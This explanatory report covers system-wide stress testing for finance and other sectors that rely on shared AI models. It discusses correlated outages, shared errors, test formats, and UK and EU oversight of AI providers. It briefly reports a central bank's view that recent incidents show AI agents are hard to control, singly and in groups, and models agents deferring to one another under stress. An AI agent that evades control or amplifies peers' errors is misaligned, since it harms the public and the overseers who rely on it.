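# System-wide stress tests and scenario exercises for sectors that depend on AI

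## What a system-wide stress test is and why shared AI changes it

A stress test checks whether an organisation or system would keep working under a specified severe shock. Central banks test whether lenders could absorb a deep recession, and grid operators check whether electricity supply would continue after the loss of a power station. A system-wide stress test applies one shock to a whole sector, or several sectors, at the same time. It focuses on critical functions, which are services such as payments or electricity supply whose interruption would seriously harm the public or the economy. Banks, utilities and hospitals now hand parts of these functions to AI models from a small number of companies. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), advances in AI are deepening the connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

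In a hypothetical example, an AI company overnight updates a model that hundreds of organisations use over the internet, and a fault in the update makes the model give too little weight to the most recent figures. At eight in the morning, three banks use it to read company accounts. It misses a run of bad results, so the banks underrate the risk on new loans. A grid operator's forecasting tool, which runs on the same model, misses a cold front and underestimates the evening's electricity demand. Two hospitals use the model to rank incoming patients, and it places some whose condition is getting worse too far down the list. None of these organisations sees an error message. Each tested its own use of the model last year and passed. Each also has a fallback, a manual process or alternative system for when it cannot trust or reach the AI service, but one hospital's fallback is to send patients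 to a neighbouring hospital that uses the same tool.

### From one firm to the whole system

In banking, where the method is most developed, the shock is usually economic. Dent, Westwood and Segoviano (2016), in *Stress testing of banks*, describe how an authority writes a "severe but plausible" scenario in which output, unemployment, house prices and share prices follow much worse paths than the authority expects. Models then estimate how those paths would affect a bank's profits and capital.

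An authority can stress-test banks one at a time, or it can give many banks the same scenario at once. Dent and colleagues see two advantages in testing them together. The results are easier to compare, and the authority learns whether a shock would hurt many banks or just a few. The second advantage matters when banks share an exposure. Ten banks may each report, correctly, that they would survive a loss on one kind of mortgage. But the economy is in a different position if all ten take that loss in the same month than if only one does, and none of the separate reports would show this.

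Besides shared exposure, a system-wide test can capture second-round effects, which are further damage caused by participants' reactions to the first shock. Dent and colleagues give the standard banking example, in which each bank sensibly lends less to limit its losses, but the squeeze on credit weakens the economy and causes more losses on existing loans. The European Central Bank built this loop into a test of euro-area banks covering 2018 to 2020, and ECB (2019) describes its core as a link between the banks' adjustments and the total credit available to the economy. ECB (2025) traced shocks through banks, insurers and investment funds, and estimated banks' second-round contagion losses at 29 basis points (0.29 of a percentage point) over the first quarter of the scenario. Investment funds were more exposed than the other sectors.

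If every firm is given the same scenario but answers as though the others would not react, the exercise picks up shared exposures but misses the effects of firms' reactions. *Designing Effective Macroprudential Stress Tests* (Demekas, 2015), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), sets two conditions for calling a test macroprudential, which means concerned with the stability of the whole financial system and not of each firm alone. The outcome has to depend on how institutions behave and interact, as well as on the size of the shock and of their buffers, and the test has to assess the resilience of the system as a whole. According to the IMF, single-firm tests are used to check whether an individual bank has enough capital or liquidity, while macroprudential tests are used to find weaknesses that call for system-wide measures. The French authorities kept their system-wide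 exercise free of supervisory consequences for individual firms. Banque de France (2026) gives its aim as a better collective understanding of systemic risk among both the industry and the authorities.

Second-round effects also occur inside AI services, where reactions can be automatic. On 23 July 2026 a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers disrupted ChatGPT and the company's other services. Service first recovered at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) reported that the supplier's automated protections against denial-of-service attacks (floods of hostile traffic) then caused a second wave of disruption, and service did not fully recover until about 2:26 p.m.

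Power grid operators have a counterpart to the macroprudential test called contingency analysis, which checks that the network stays within its limits after the loss of specified components, such as a generator or a transmission line. The basic standard is N-1, the rule that a grid must withstand the loss of any single component. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* lists it among the key concepts behind North American reliability standards. The rule for the western US grid, as Dagle (2017) quotes it, requires the operator to prevent cascading outages from any single contingency and also from combinations that are likely enough. Operators do this work in advance because when a line drops out, power shifts onto the remaining lines too fast for anyone to step in. Computer systems can fail in much the same way. In an incident OpenAI has described, one copy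 of a database went offline for maintenance, its traffic moved to the other copies, and automatic retries added to the load until requests failed. If one fault disconnects several machines, grid engineers treat it as one contingency. By that reasoning, a forecasting model that forty wind farms share is a single component, although no network diagram shows it.

Both methods are decades old. Bank trading desks began testing their portfolios against scenarios in the early 1990s, and the IMF and World Bank began applying the technique to whole financial systems in 1999. Regulators made it a central tool only after the financial crisis, with a US test of the largest banks in 2009 and an annual Bank of England programme from 2014. The grid's approach goes back to the 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States. According to the National Academies, utilities responded by voluntarily forming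 regional reliability bodies.

### Outages, provider failures and correlated misbehaviour

In a correlated failure, several systems fail in the same way at the same time because they share a model, provider, data source or setting. With AI, three shocks can start such a failure, and they need different defences.

In a model outage, one model stops responding to all its users. They know at once, and an organisation that has arranged access to a rival model can switch.

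In a provider failure, the company that runs the model stops providing service, or one of its suppliers does, such as a cloud region, a computing centre or a network operator. Everything that depends on that service fails at the same time, possibly including the rival model meant as the fallback.

In correlated misbehaviour, as in the invented morning above, the service stays online and answers at its normal speed but is wrong in the same direction for all its users. A second model helps only if somebody notices a reason to consult it. Even then, it may be wrong in the same way if both models learned from the same data.

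It can be hard to tell an outage from a provider failure from outside, as was clear on the morning of 3 September 2026, when the AI services ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within hours of each other. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that all three rarely go down at once. The companies gave separate explanations. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, which began at around 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and was fixed about half an hour later. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem whose effects ended by 9:16 a.m. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

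That apology suggests that other companies' services depended on the same building, but it does not establish that OpenAI's or Anthropic's did, and no public information has confirmed a common cause. Three unrelated faults on one morning would be a coincidence, though services that fail often will sometimes fail at the same time. Whether the outages shared a cause made little practical difference that morning to a hospital or bank that had planned to switch to a competitor. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* compared the published timelines and concluded that such backup plans have a weakness. Stress test designers still need to consider the cause, because the probability of three independent failures is very different from the probability of one shared failure.

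### How shared errors add up

Correlated misbehaviour is the hardest of these shocks to picture, and a short piece of arithmetic helps. Suppose n organisations each run an AI system that makes a numerical estimate, say of next year's loan losses. Let σ be the standard deviation of each system's error, a measure of how far it typically strays. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two systems, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average error (the square of its standard deviation) is then

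σ²[(1−ρ)/n + ρ]

The variance of the sum of the n errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²/n + ρσ²(n−1)/n, which rearranges to the expression above. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, credits the result to classical portfolio and ensemble theory. The systems must have equal variances, but the correlation can differ between pairs, in which case ρ is the average.

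For n = 100 systems with ρ = 0, the variance of the average error is σ²/100 and the standard deviation is 0.10σ, one-tenth that of a single system. If ρ = 0.3, the variance is σ²(0.007 + 0.3) = 0.307σ² and the standard deviation is about 0.55σ, so averaging reduces the standard deviation by about 45% instead of 90%. The table gives the standard deviation of the average error in multiples of σ.

| Number of systems | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
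| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Going from 100 systems to 1,000 barely changes the values in the last two columns. Each system's error has a private part with variance (1−ρ)σ² and a shared part with variance ρσ². The private parts differ between systems, so they increasingly cancel as the group grows; they supply the first term of the formula. The shared part is the same in every system, so averaging leaves it unchanged. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening AI benchmarks, derives an expression of the same form and draws the same conclusion about adding models that behave alike.

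Another measure of the loss is the number of independent systems that would do as well. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, calculates this number for n systems as n/(1 + (n−1)ρ). At ρ = 0.3, a hundred systems are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. In the study's measurements, pools of four nominally different models were equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.9 independent models, depending on the imaging task.

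Suppose each of 100 banks misjudges its loan losses with a standard deviation (σ) of £10 million. Their combined error has a standard deviation of £100 million if the errors are independent, and about £554 million if the correlation between each pair of banks' errors (ρ) is 0.3. Each bank's own figure is £10 million in both cases. A bank that tests only itself measures σ but cannot measure ρ, so 100 thorough and honest firm-level tests would give the same results in the safer system as in the more dangerous one.

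A correlation of 0.3 is illustrative but plausible. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that AI agents (systems that take actions rather than only give advice) often share systematic errors when they run on the same model and prompt. Different models also make correlated errors. Chen found average correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between the mistakes of 15 models, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.6 for numerical estimates.

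The formula relies on pairwise correlation, which does not determine how often all the systems fail together. Imagine three systems that each fail half the time. If they are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. Now suppose there are four equally likely outcomes: only the first system fails, only the second, only the third, or all three. Each system still fails half the time and every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three now fail together one time in four. If the four equally likely outcomes are instead no failures or the failure of any one pair, the failure rates and correlations are unchanged, but all three never fail together. Chen proves this in general and finds that it matters in practice. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models in a pool missed the same question 5.2% of the time, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a standard statistical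 model fitted to their pairwise correlations. A stress test therefore needs at least one scenario in which everything that shares a component fails at once, whatever the measured ρ.

Rare faults make this worse. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies a population of agents built on one foundation model, the large general-purpose model beneath many products, and treats a bad update as a common shock that hits all of them. It measures risk by expected shortfall, the average loss across a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose each agent has a fault on one day in a hundred and loses 100 units that day. If the faults are independent, a very large population loses close to 1 unit per agent every day, and its worst days are much like its ordinary ones. If the faults all happen on the same day, the expected loss is still 1 unit per agent per day, but the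 average over the worst 5% of days is 20 units per agent, however many agents there are. In records that happen not to include a bad day, the agents' errors could look entirely independent.

Nagaraj and Lee then let the agents respond to one another, which adds second-round effects to the calculation. If each agent passes on a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers, the total grows by a factor of 1/(1−λ), so λ = 0.5 doubles it. The parameters are illustrative, and nobody has calibrated them to a real market. Still, one result shows a limit of the obvious remedy, spreading organisations across many different models. Even if the agents share no model and their errors are independent, they could defer to each other more under stress. If that raises λ from 0.2 on a calm day to 0.6 on a bad one, the multiplier goes from 1.25 to 2.5, and the average harm doubles across the whole population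 at once.

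## Choosing the type of test and who runs it

The choice of test depends on what the organisers want to find out, and then on who has the information and authority to find it out. No single exercise would have caught every failure in the invented scenario of the faulty update. A test of bank capital, for example, would have measured the bad loans but missed the hospital whose backup was a neighbouring hospital using the same tool.

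### Six kinds of test

Costs in the table are relative. They reflect staff time and the risk to live services.

| Test | Question | Participants | Cost | Output | AI shock it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital or liquidity stress test | Could banks absorb these losses or withdrawals? | Banks and their supervisor | High: months of modelling | Shortfalls of capital or cash | Shared errors in lending or valuation, once converted into money |
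| Operational resilience stress test | Could critical functions resume in time? | Firms, payment and settlement systems, an authority, ideally suppliers | Medium to high: data and workshops over many months | Recovery times and gaps in plans | Provider failure, long model outage, cyber attack |
| System-wide exploratory scenario (SWES) | How would firms' reactions change the shock? | Many kinds of financial firm and a central bank | Highest: repeated rounds | A picture of combined behaviour | Correlated misbehaviour in trading or lending |
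| Tabletop exercise | Who would decide what, and on what information? | Managers, authorities and providers from any sector | Low: preparation and about a day | Gaps in roles, contacts and plans | Any, including faults that nobody notices at first |
| Live failover test | Does the fallback work under real load? | Usually one firm and its suppliers | Medium, plus risk to customers | Measured switching times and error rates | Model outage |
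| Reverse stress test | What could cause this unacceptable outcome? | Risk staff, or an authority for a whole sector | Low to medium | Combinations of failures that would be enough | Hidden dependence on one provider |

A capital stress test starts from a loss, so the organisers must first estimate the loss that the AI fault would cause. For the hundred banks in the earlier calculation, with the same standard deviation of £10 million and correlation of 0.3, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of √0.3 × £10 million, or about £5.5 million. If the shared error is two standard deviations in the costly direction, each bank loses about £11 million more than it expected, and the hundred together lose £1.1 billion more. The test shows which banks would then run short of capital. It does not show whether anyone would notice the fault in the second month or the tenth, although the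 size of the loss depends on that.

Banks can calculate the results of a stress test themselves, or the authority can calculate them with its own models, which is called a top-down test. In June 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board agreed to a more system-wide approach, which includes developing a top-down stress test of the whole system. A top-down test needs little work from firms and treats them all alike. But the authority's model of a bank will not include the AI system that priced the bank's loans unless somebody has collected information about that system.

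An operational resilience stress test assumes a disruption and measures how long it affects customers. The result is compared with an impact tolerance, set before the test, which is the longest or largest disruption to a critical function judged bearable. Suppose an AI service checks 2,000 suspicious payments an hour for a bank. It fails at 9 a.m., and the staff who take over can check only 500 an hour by hand, so the backlog grows by 1,500 an hour. When the service returns at 3 p.m., 9,000 payments are waiting. It can check 4,000 an hour, but 2,000 new ones keep arriving, so clearing the backlog takes another four and a half hours, until 7:30 p.m. If the bank's impact tolerance requires the backlog to be cleared by 6 p.m., the bank fails the test, even though the outage ended three hours before the deadline.

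A team twice the size would leave 6,000 payments waiting at 3 p.m. and clear them at exactly 6 p.m. The bank might arrange for the extra staff through an agency and pass its own test. If four other banks have made the same arrangement with that agency, all five plans could fail in a real disruption, and only a test that includes all five banks would reveal this.

In a SWES, many kinds of financial firm respond to one scenario and to each other's responses. It is the most demanding of the six to run, and it is the natural choice when the danger comes from firms' reactions, for example if AI trading systems all respond to a fall in prices by selling.

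A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, without touching live systems. Staff from a hospital and a bank can join the same discussion, which makes it the easiest format to extend across sectors. Its weakness is that participants report intentions, which nobody in the room can check. For example, a manager may say that the firm would switch to a second model within ten minutes.

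A live failover test checks the fallback by moving real work to it from the main system. It is of little use for assessing a model that stays online and gives bad answers, because nothing triggers the switch. It can also mislead about a sector-wide failure, because a rival provider that easily handles one bank's traffic on a quiet Sunday may not handle forty banks' traffic on a Monday morning.

A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to what could cause it. Suppose 40% of a country's card payments stop. Bank A handles 25% of the country's card payments and screens them for fraud with one AI company's model. Bank B handles 15% and buys its screening from a specialist vendor, whose product runs on the same model. If both banks block payments they cannot screen, the failure of that one AI company would stop the full 40%. Bank B would not have found this shared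 dependency from its own list of suppliers, which includes only the vendor.

These methods work well in sequence. A reverse stress test costs little and can identify the combinations worth studying. A tabletop exercise then reveals the assumptions in people's plans, and a failover test can check the assumption those plans depend on most. A firm can do all of this alone, but a SWES or a sector-wide operational test needs somebody who can see many firms' answers at once, usually a central bank or regulator.

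### The Treasury Committee and the Bank of England

In the UK, Parliament and the central bank have argued in public about how much of this testing AI needs. In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. The Committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Designation gives financial regulators oversight of suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The power had existed for more than a year, and the Committee could not see why the Treasury had been so slow to use it.

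The Bank replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" charge and listed the work under way. The Bank had consulted on AI in 2022, included AI in its 2023 principles for managing the risk of faulty models, and surveyed firms' use of AI every two years. She added that the industry had welcomed the Bank's flexible approach. The industry's approval is some evidence that the rules are workable, but much weaker evidence that they are sufficient. Her more substantial argument was that, on the Bank's evidence, financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that would threaten the whole system, although the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

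The two sides were closer on stress testing than the tone suggests. Breeden agreed that it was valuable and said that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its existing cyber and operational tests. Separate scenario analysis of AI's economic effects would feed into its wider stress testing, including system-wide exercises. The two sides still disagreed about whether AI needs its own tests. There is a good case for using the existing ones, because an AI fault harms the public through payments, lending and markets, which those tests already cover, and firms already have staff who know how to run them. The risk is that organisers also reuse familiar scenarios, such as recessions and outages, and could easily leave out a service that stays online but produces wrong results.

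The argument about timing faced a test within two weeks of the letter, when Anthropic launched Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Committee gave the Bank partial credit for its plans but criticised the Treasury for still not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of the year.

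By July the Bank was describing a more serious threat. Its governor, Bailey (2026), wrote in a further letter to the Committee that the Bank's tests would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once and to correlated failures along technology supply chains. He also described how systemic trouble could arise without an attacker. If AI finds software flaws much faster, firms and their suppliers must install fixes much faster too, and hurried fixes cause errors and outages. An operational test could include this by having several suppliers issue urgent updates in the same week, one of them faulty.

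### The 2027 test and the next SWES

The Bank of England's main tool for this kind of disruption is the test described in its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. CORST is meant to reveal weaknesses in the sector, assess how well firms can respond and recover together, and help them understand their own part in keeping the system stable. The Bank invites all systemically important firms in rotation, and participation is voluntary. Bodies it does not regulate can join as observers and advisers.

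Two earlier rounds, then called cyber stress tests, show what such an exercise can produce. In 2022 the Bank of England had providers and users of a retail payments scheme model an incident that corrupted data. One lesson was that firms should plan ways to reduce harm to customers, such as extending credit, as well as another way to make the payment. The Bank says its Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the stability of the financial system, revised its impact tolerance for payments as a result. The 2024 round covered wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. Participants supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops, and the Bank found that firms needed to better understand how their own actions affect financial stability.

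The 2026 test, which began in April, covers disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers. The 2027 test will include a scenario about frontier AI, the most capable models available. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes the plan, which the Bank of England confirmed in its November *Financial Stability Report*. The scenario will cover AI-related operational disruption and how individual firms and the sector respond and restore services. In a survey of firms by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents thought that the cyber abilities of frontier AI would have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The Bank also writes in the November report that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both singly and in groups.

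The plan only partly meets the Committee's first demand. The Committee asked for tests of AI-driven market shocks, but the 2027 scenario, as Business Quarter describes it, is about cyber incidents and interrupted services. A bank could do well in it without learning what happens when its trading models and its competitors' models all sell at once. The Bank expects to publish findings from the 2026 test in summer 2027. On the same timetable, the AI findings would not arrive until 2028, after several more generations of models.

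A SWES would be the better fit for a market shock, but the Bank has not committed to one on AI. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, cites three unnamed people. One said that AI turmoil was among the options for the next SWES, another that the Bank had decided nothing, and the third that there were other candidates. The current SWES, the Bank's second, covers private markets and ends in 2027. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development. This economic shock does not show what would happen if the AI systems that firms use went wrong.

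### Powers over AI providers

A regulator can press a bank to join a test, but it needs a separate legal power over the bank's suppliers. The UK's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. The Treasury has therefore acted on the cloud half of the Committee's second demand, but by early December it had not designated OpenAI or Anthropic.

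Designation lets the regulators gather information, assess the provider's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. Under the UK rules, a designated provider must also test its services against severe but plausible disruption and rehearse its incident plan with some of its financial clients. The power covers only the systemic services the provider sells to the financial sector. If a designated cloud company hosts another company's AI model, that does not bring the model's developer into the regime.

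The rules bind a company only after formal designation, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* puts the length of that process at about six months, and it usually starts with a regulator's recommendation. If a regulator recommended an AI developer in December 2026, the decision would come around June 2027, possibly after that year's stress test had begun. The Treasury also expects to designate few companies, Wraight reports. Breeden's letter left open the possibility of designating an AI provider if its failure would threaten financial stability.

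The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and has used it more widely, designating 19 providers according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that EU supervisors deal with these companies directly to judge whether their risk management is adequate. Supervisors can demand information, carry out inspections, and fine a provider that refuses up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. Under DORA, a financial firm's contract with a supplier that supports a critical function must also oblige the supplier to cooperate in certain simulated attacks on the firm's live systems. This clause applies whether or not the supplier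 is designated, so it could reach an AI developer sooner than the UK regime. But it only secures help with one firm's security test, not participation in a sector-wide exercise.

The United States has no direct counterpart to these lists. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal regulators can examine work that a supplier does for a bank as if the bank did it on its own premises, without first designating the supplier. But Congress had cheque sorting and bookkeeping in mind, and lawyers could argue about how far the act extends to a general-purpose model that a bank pays for by the query. The act also does not cover suppliers to independent insurers or investment funds.

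### Testing without the provider

AI developers in the UK can currently decline to take part in a test. The Bank of England's voluntary format could include a developer as an observer. However, the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* lists banks, market infrastructures and public authorities, but no AI companies, as members of a group set up in July 2026. This gap matters because financial firms buy much of their AI from other companies. The Bank and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to the firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

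If the provider does not take part, the organisers have to guess how long the disruption would last, and the result can depend on that guess. In the payments example, a six-hour outage made the bank miss its deadline by an hour and a half. If the outage lasts two hours, only 3,000 payments build up, and the bank clears them by 12:30 p.m., well before the deadline. Customers cannot reliably estimate the duration themselves. In OpenAI's July 2026 outage, for example, service recovered briefly and then failed again.

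Without the provider in the test, participants also have to guess what it would do. It might ration its remaining capacity, and a hospital and a bank would both want to know which of them has priority. It might roll the model back to an earlier version, which could fix one customer's problem but break another's software. The test would then miss these second-round effects. The provider may also be the only party that knows whether its service and a rival's depend on the same computing centre. In a case of correlated misbehaviour, each customer sees only its own outputs, while the provider can compare complaints from all customers and check its recent changes.

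Organisers can fill some of these gaps by running the scenario with several outage lengths, taking details from providers' published incident reports, or asking an experienced engineer to play the provider. These methods do not show how the provider itself would behave, or whether anyone there would answer a bank's call at 8 a.m. Requiring providers to take part also has limits. A company with thousands of business customers cannot join a separate exercise with each of them, which is a practical argument for a few large shared tests. A provider that attends only because it must may also send a lawyer with a prepared statement instead of the engineer the test needs.

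Designating many more critical third parties would not help most other sectors, because the UK regime covers only services to finance. A hospital or grid operator that relies on the same model would gain no power to make its developer take part in a test. Bailey also points to technology companies that fall below the threshold for designation but provide important services to several sectors. He adds that finance depends on energy and telecoms, which the Bank does not supervise, so the government or several regulators together would need to convene a test that follows an AI failure from the grid into the banks.

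## Finding out where AI is used in critical functions

Even an authority that can convene everyone cannot write a useful scenario until it knows which critical functions use AI and which of those uses would fail together. If the organisers do not know that a grid operator's forecast and a hospital's patient ranking run on the same model, they will not put both into one scenario. Most firms keep a list of suppliers and some keep a list of AI systems, but a test needs a record that links each AI system to its suppliers and to the function it serves.

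### What to record

Each record should describe one use of AI in one critical function. If a bank uses a model both to screen payments and to draft marketing emails, only the screening needs a full record. The table shows the seven fields filled in for the bank in the earlier payments example, with some invented details.

| Field | Example entry | Why the organisers need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function served | Screening suspicious payments, 2,000 an hour | To decide whether the use belongs in the test and how much weight it deserves |
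| Model and version | Model A, newest release; the provider updates it without notice | To find everyone whom a faulty update would reach |
| Provider and its own suppliers | Screening vendor, the AI company behind Model A, the cloud region where it runs | To find shared dependencies behind different vendors |
| Degree of autonomy | Blocks payments by itself; staff can release them | To judge how far an error spreads before a person sees it |
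| Time until an error does harm | About five hours in an outage | To set the deadline for a working replacement |
| Fallback | Staff check 500 payments an hour by hand | To estimate the backlog and see who else relies on the same staff |
| Time to switch | Three days to a second vendor; nobody has tried it | To compare with the deadline |

The five hours follow from the earlier figures. The backlog grows by 1,500 payments an hour from 9 a.m., shrinks by 2,000 an hour once the service returns, and must be gone by 6 p.m. After an outage of T hours, the bank needs 1,500T/2,000 = 0.75T hours to catch up. It meets the deadline only if T + 0.75T is at most 9 hours, so T can be at most about 5.1 hours. The bank therefore needs a working service by about 2:08 p.m., which rules out a vendor that takes three days to connect.

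That calculation assumes that the bank notices the failure at once. If the service stays online but gives wrong answers, the bank must notice the fault and switch before an error does harm. The deadline depends on the function as well as the model. If a tool gives a patient too low a priority, the patient may come to harm within the hour, while a bank that misjudges its loans may have months to find out.

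The version of a model can be hard to establish. Providers often let customers call a model by a general name that points to the newest release, so a bank may run a different model on Tuesday from the one it tested on Monday. The bank should record the version as "newest release", because this arrangement exposes it to faulty updates. It should also list the suppliers of its fallback, which may rely on the same model.

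### Ways to collect the records

A survey is the cheapest way to cover a whole sector, but the answers are rarely detailed enough for a test. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the FCA asked firms to list their top three providers of cloud services, models and data. The answers show which providers recur across the sector, but not which payment service would stop if one of them failed.

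Outsourcing registers come closer to showing where critical functions use AI. Under DORA, EU financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for information technology services. It must also include important subcontractors for services that support critical functions. But a register organised by contract can miss AI. One cloud contract may give a bank access to dozens of models, and a supplier may add AI to accounting software that the bank bought years ago without a new contract. Firms in the 2024 survey named embedded or "hidden" models among the three risks they expected to increase most over the next three years.

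A supervisor can instead send firms a mandatory request for the fields in the table. But firms can report only what they know, and many know little about the AI they buy. In the Bank and FCA's 2026 survey, only 24% of respondents said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about security, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Somebody therefore has to ask the vendors, since stricter questions to the banks would not fill that gap. The legal powers to question vendors vary by country and sector.

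Auditors can compare the official list with what staff do, but they work slowly and cover few organisations. GovTech describes an audit by the New York state comptroller's office that examined AI at four state agencies between January 2019 and November 2024 and called the state's central guidance and oversight "inadequate". That is useful evidence about governance, but people designing a stress test need to know which AI systems the agencies use now.

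Technical discovery means looking for AI in network traffic, login records and software bills. It is the best of these methods for finding tools that staff use without approval. Such use can weaken a fallback. If clerks who are supposed to check payments by hand have been pasting the difficult ones into a chatbot, they may manage far fewer than 500 an hour on the day the chatbot fails too. Discovery misses AI use on staff's own phones. It also misses the model behind a purchased product, because the bank's network logs show traffic going to the vendor but not where the vendor sends it next.

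Past outages can help with that last problem. If a vendor's tool failed and recovered at the same times as OpenAI's services did on 23 July 2026, it probably depends on OpenAI or on the same infrastructure supplier. The evidence is weaker for 3 September, when three AI companies had overlapping outages. Neither day's outages would reveal the dependence of a vendor that switched smoothly to another model.

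Since every method has gaps, it makes sense to start from the function. The organisers can follow one payment from the customer's instruction to settlement and ask at each step which software makes or influences a decision. They can then use the register to identify the supplier, ask the supplier about the model, and check its answers against outage logs. This takes longer than a questionnaire, but it can find AI that nobody thought to list.

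### What financial firms report

The most recent figures for UK finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in its series of surveys with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about AI agents. The table gives their answers, converted from percentages to approximate numbers of firms.

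| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms | Firms out of 105 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The rows overlap because one firm can use several kinds of agent. The figures are shares of firms, not systems, so a bank with one agent counts the same as a bank with five hundred. The top row includes software that only gives advice, so the share of firms that let AI act is at least 46% but could be well below the headline 80%.

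Few firms let agents perform the most sensitive tasks. No more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, including plans for the coming year. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far. A scenario for 2027 can therefore focus mainly on AI that advises people. Such AI can still spread a shared error if staff at many firms follow its advice.

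Survey wording can change these figures greatly. CIO Dive cites a June report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the financial firms surveyed, against 2% with broad autonomy in the UK survey. Both figures could be accurate, because the samples differ and "autonomy" can mean sorting emails unprompted or moving money. A test record should state what the agent is permitted to do, for example "may block a payment of up to £10,000 without approval".

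Dependence on outside companies is growing. DIGIT reports that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey, up from 33% in 2024. Among high-materiality systems, the third-party share rose from 35% to the 53% Wraight reported. The regulators warn against close comparisons because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. A few large firms could also move these figures by themselves, because the median large international bank had 49 uses of AI in 2024, compared with nine for the median respondent.

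Concentration is high among cloud providers, and it was rising among model providers when the Bank last published comparable figures. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported relationships in 2026. In 2024, the top three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named. The top three model providers' share rose from 18% in 2022 to 44% in 2024. These figures are shares of mentions, so they don't measure how much a firm depends on each provider. A bank that uses all three big cloud companies adds three mentions whether it could switch between them quickly or would stop working if any one failed.

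The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions, including 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 financial authorities. Among the financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. The top three cloud providers served more than 80% of the firms. Since 76% and 57% add up to 133%, at least a third of the firms must use both OpenAI and Google. Those firms already have accounts with two suppliers, which could help if one failed, but they may use them for different tasks, such as customer service and writing code.

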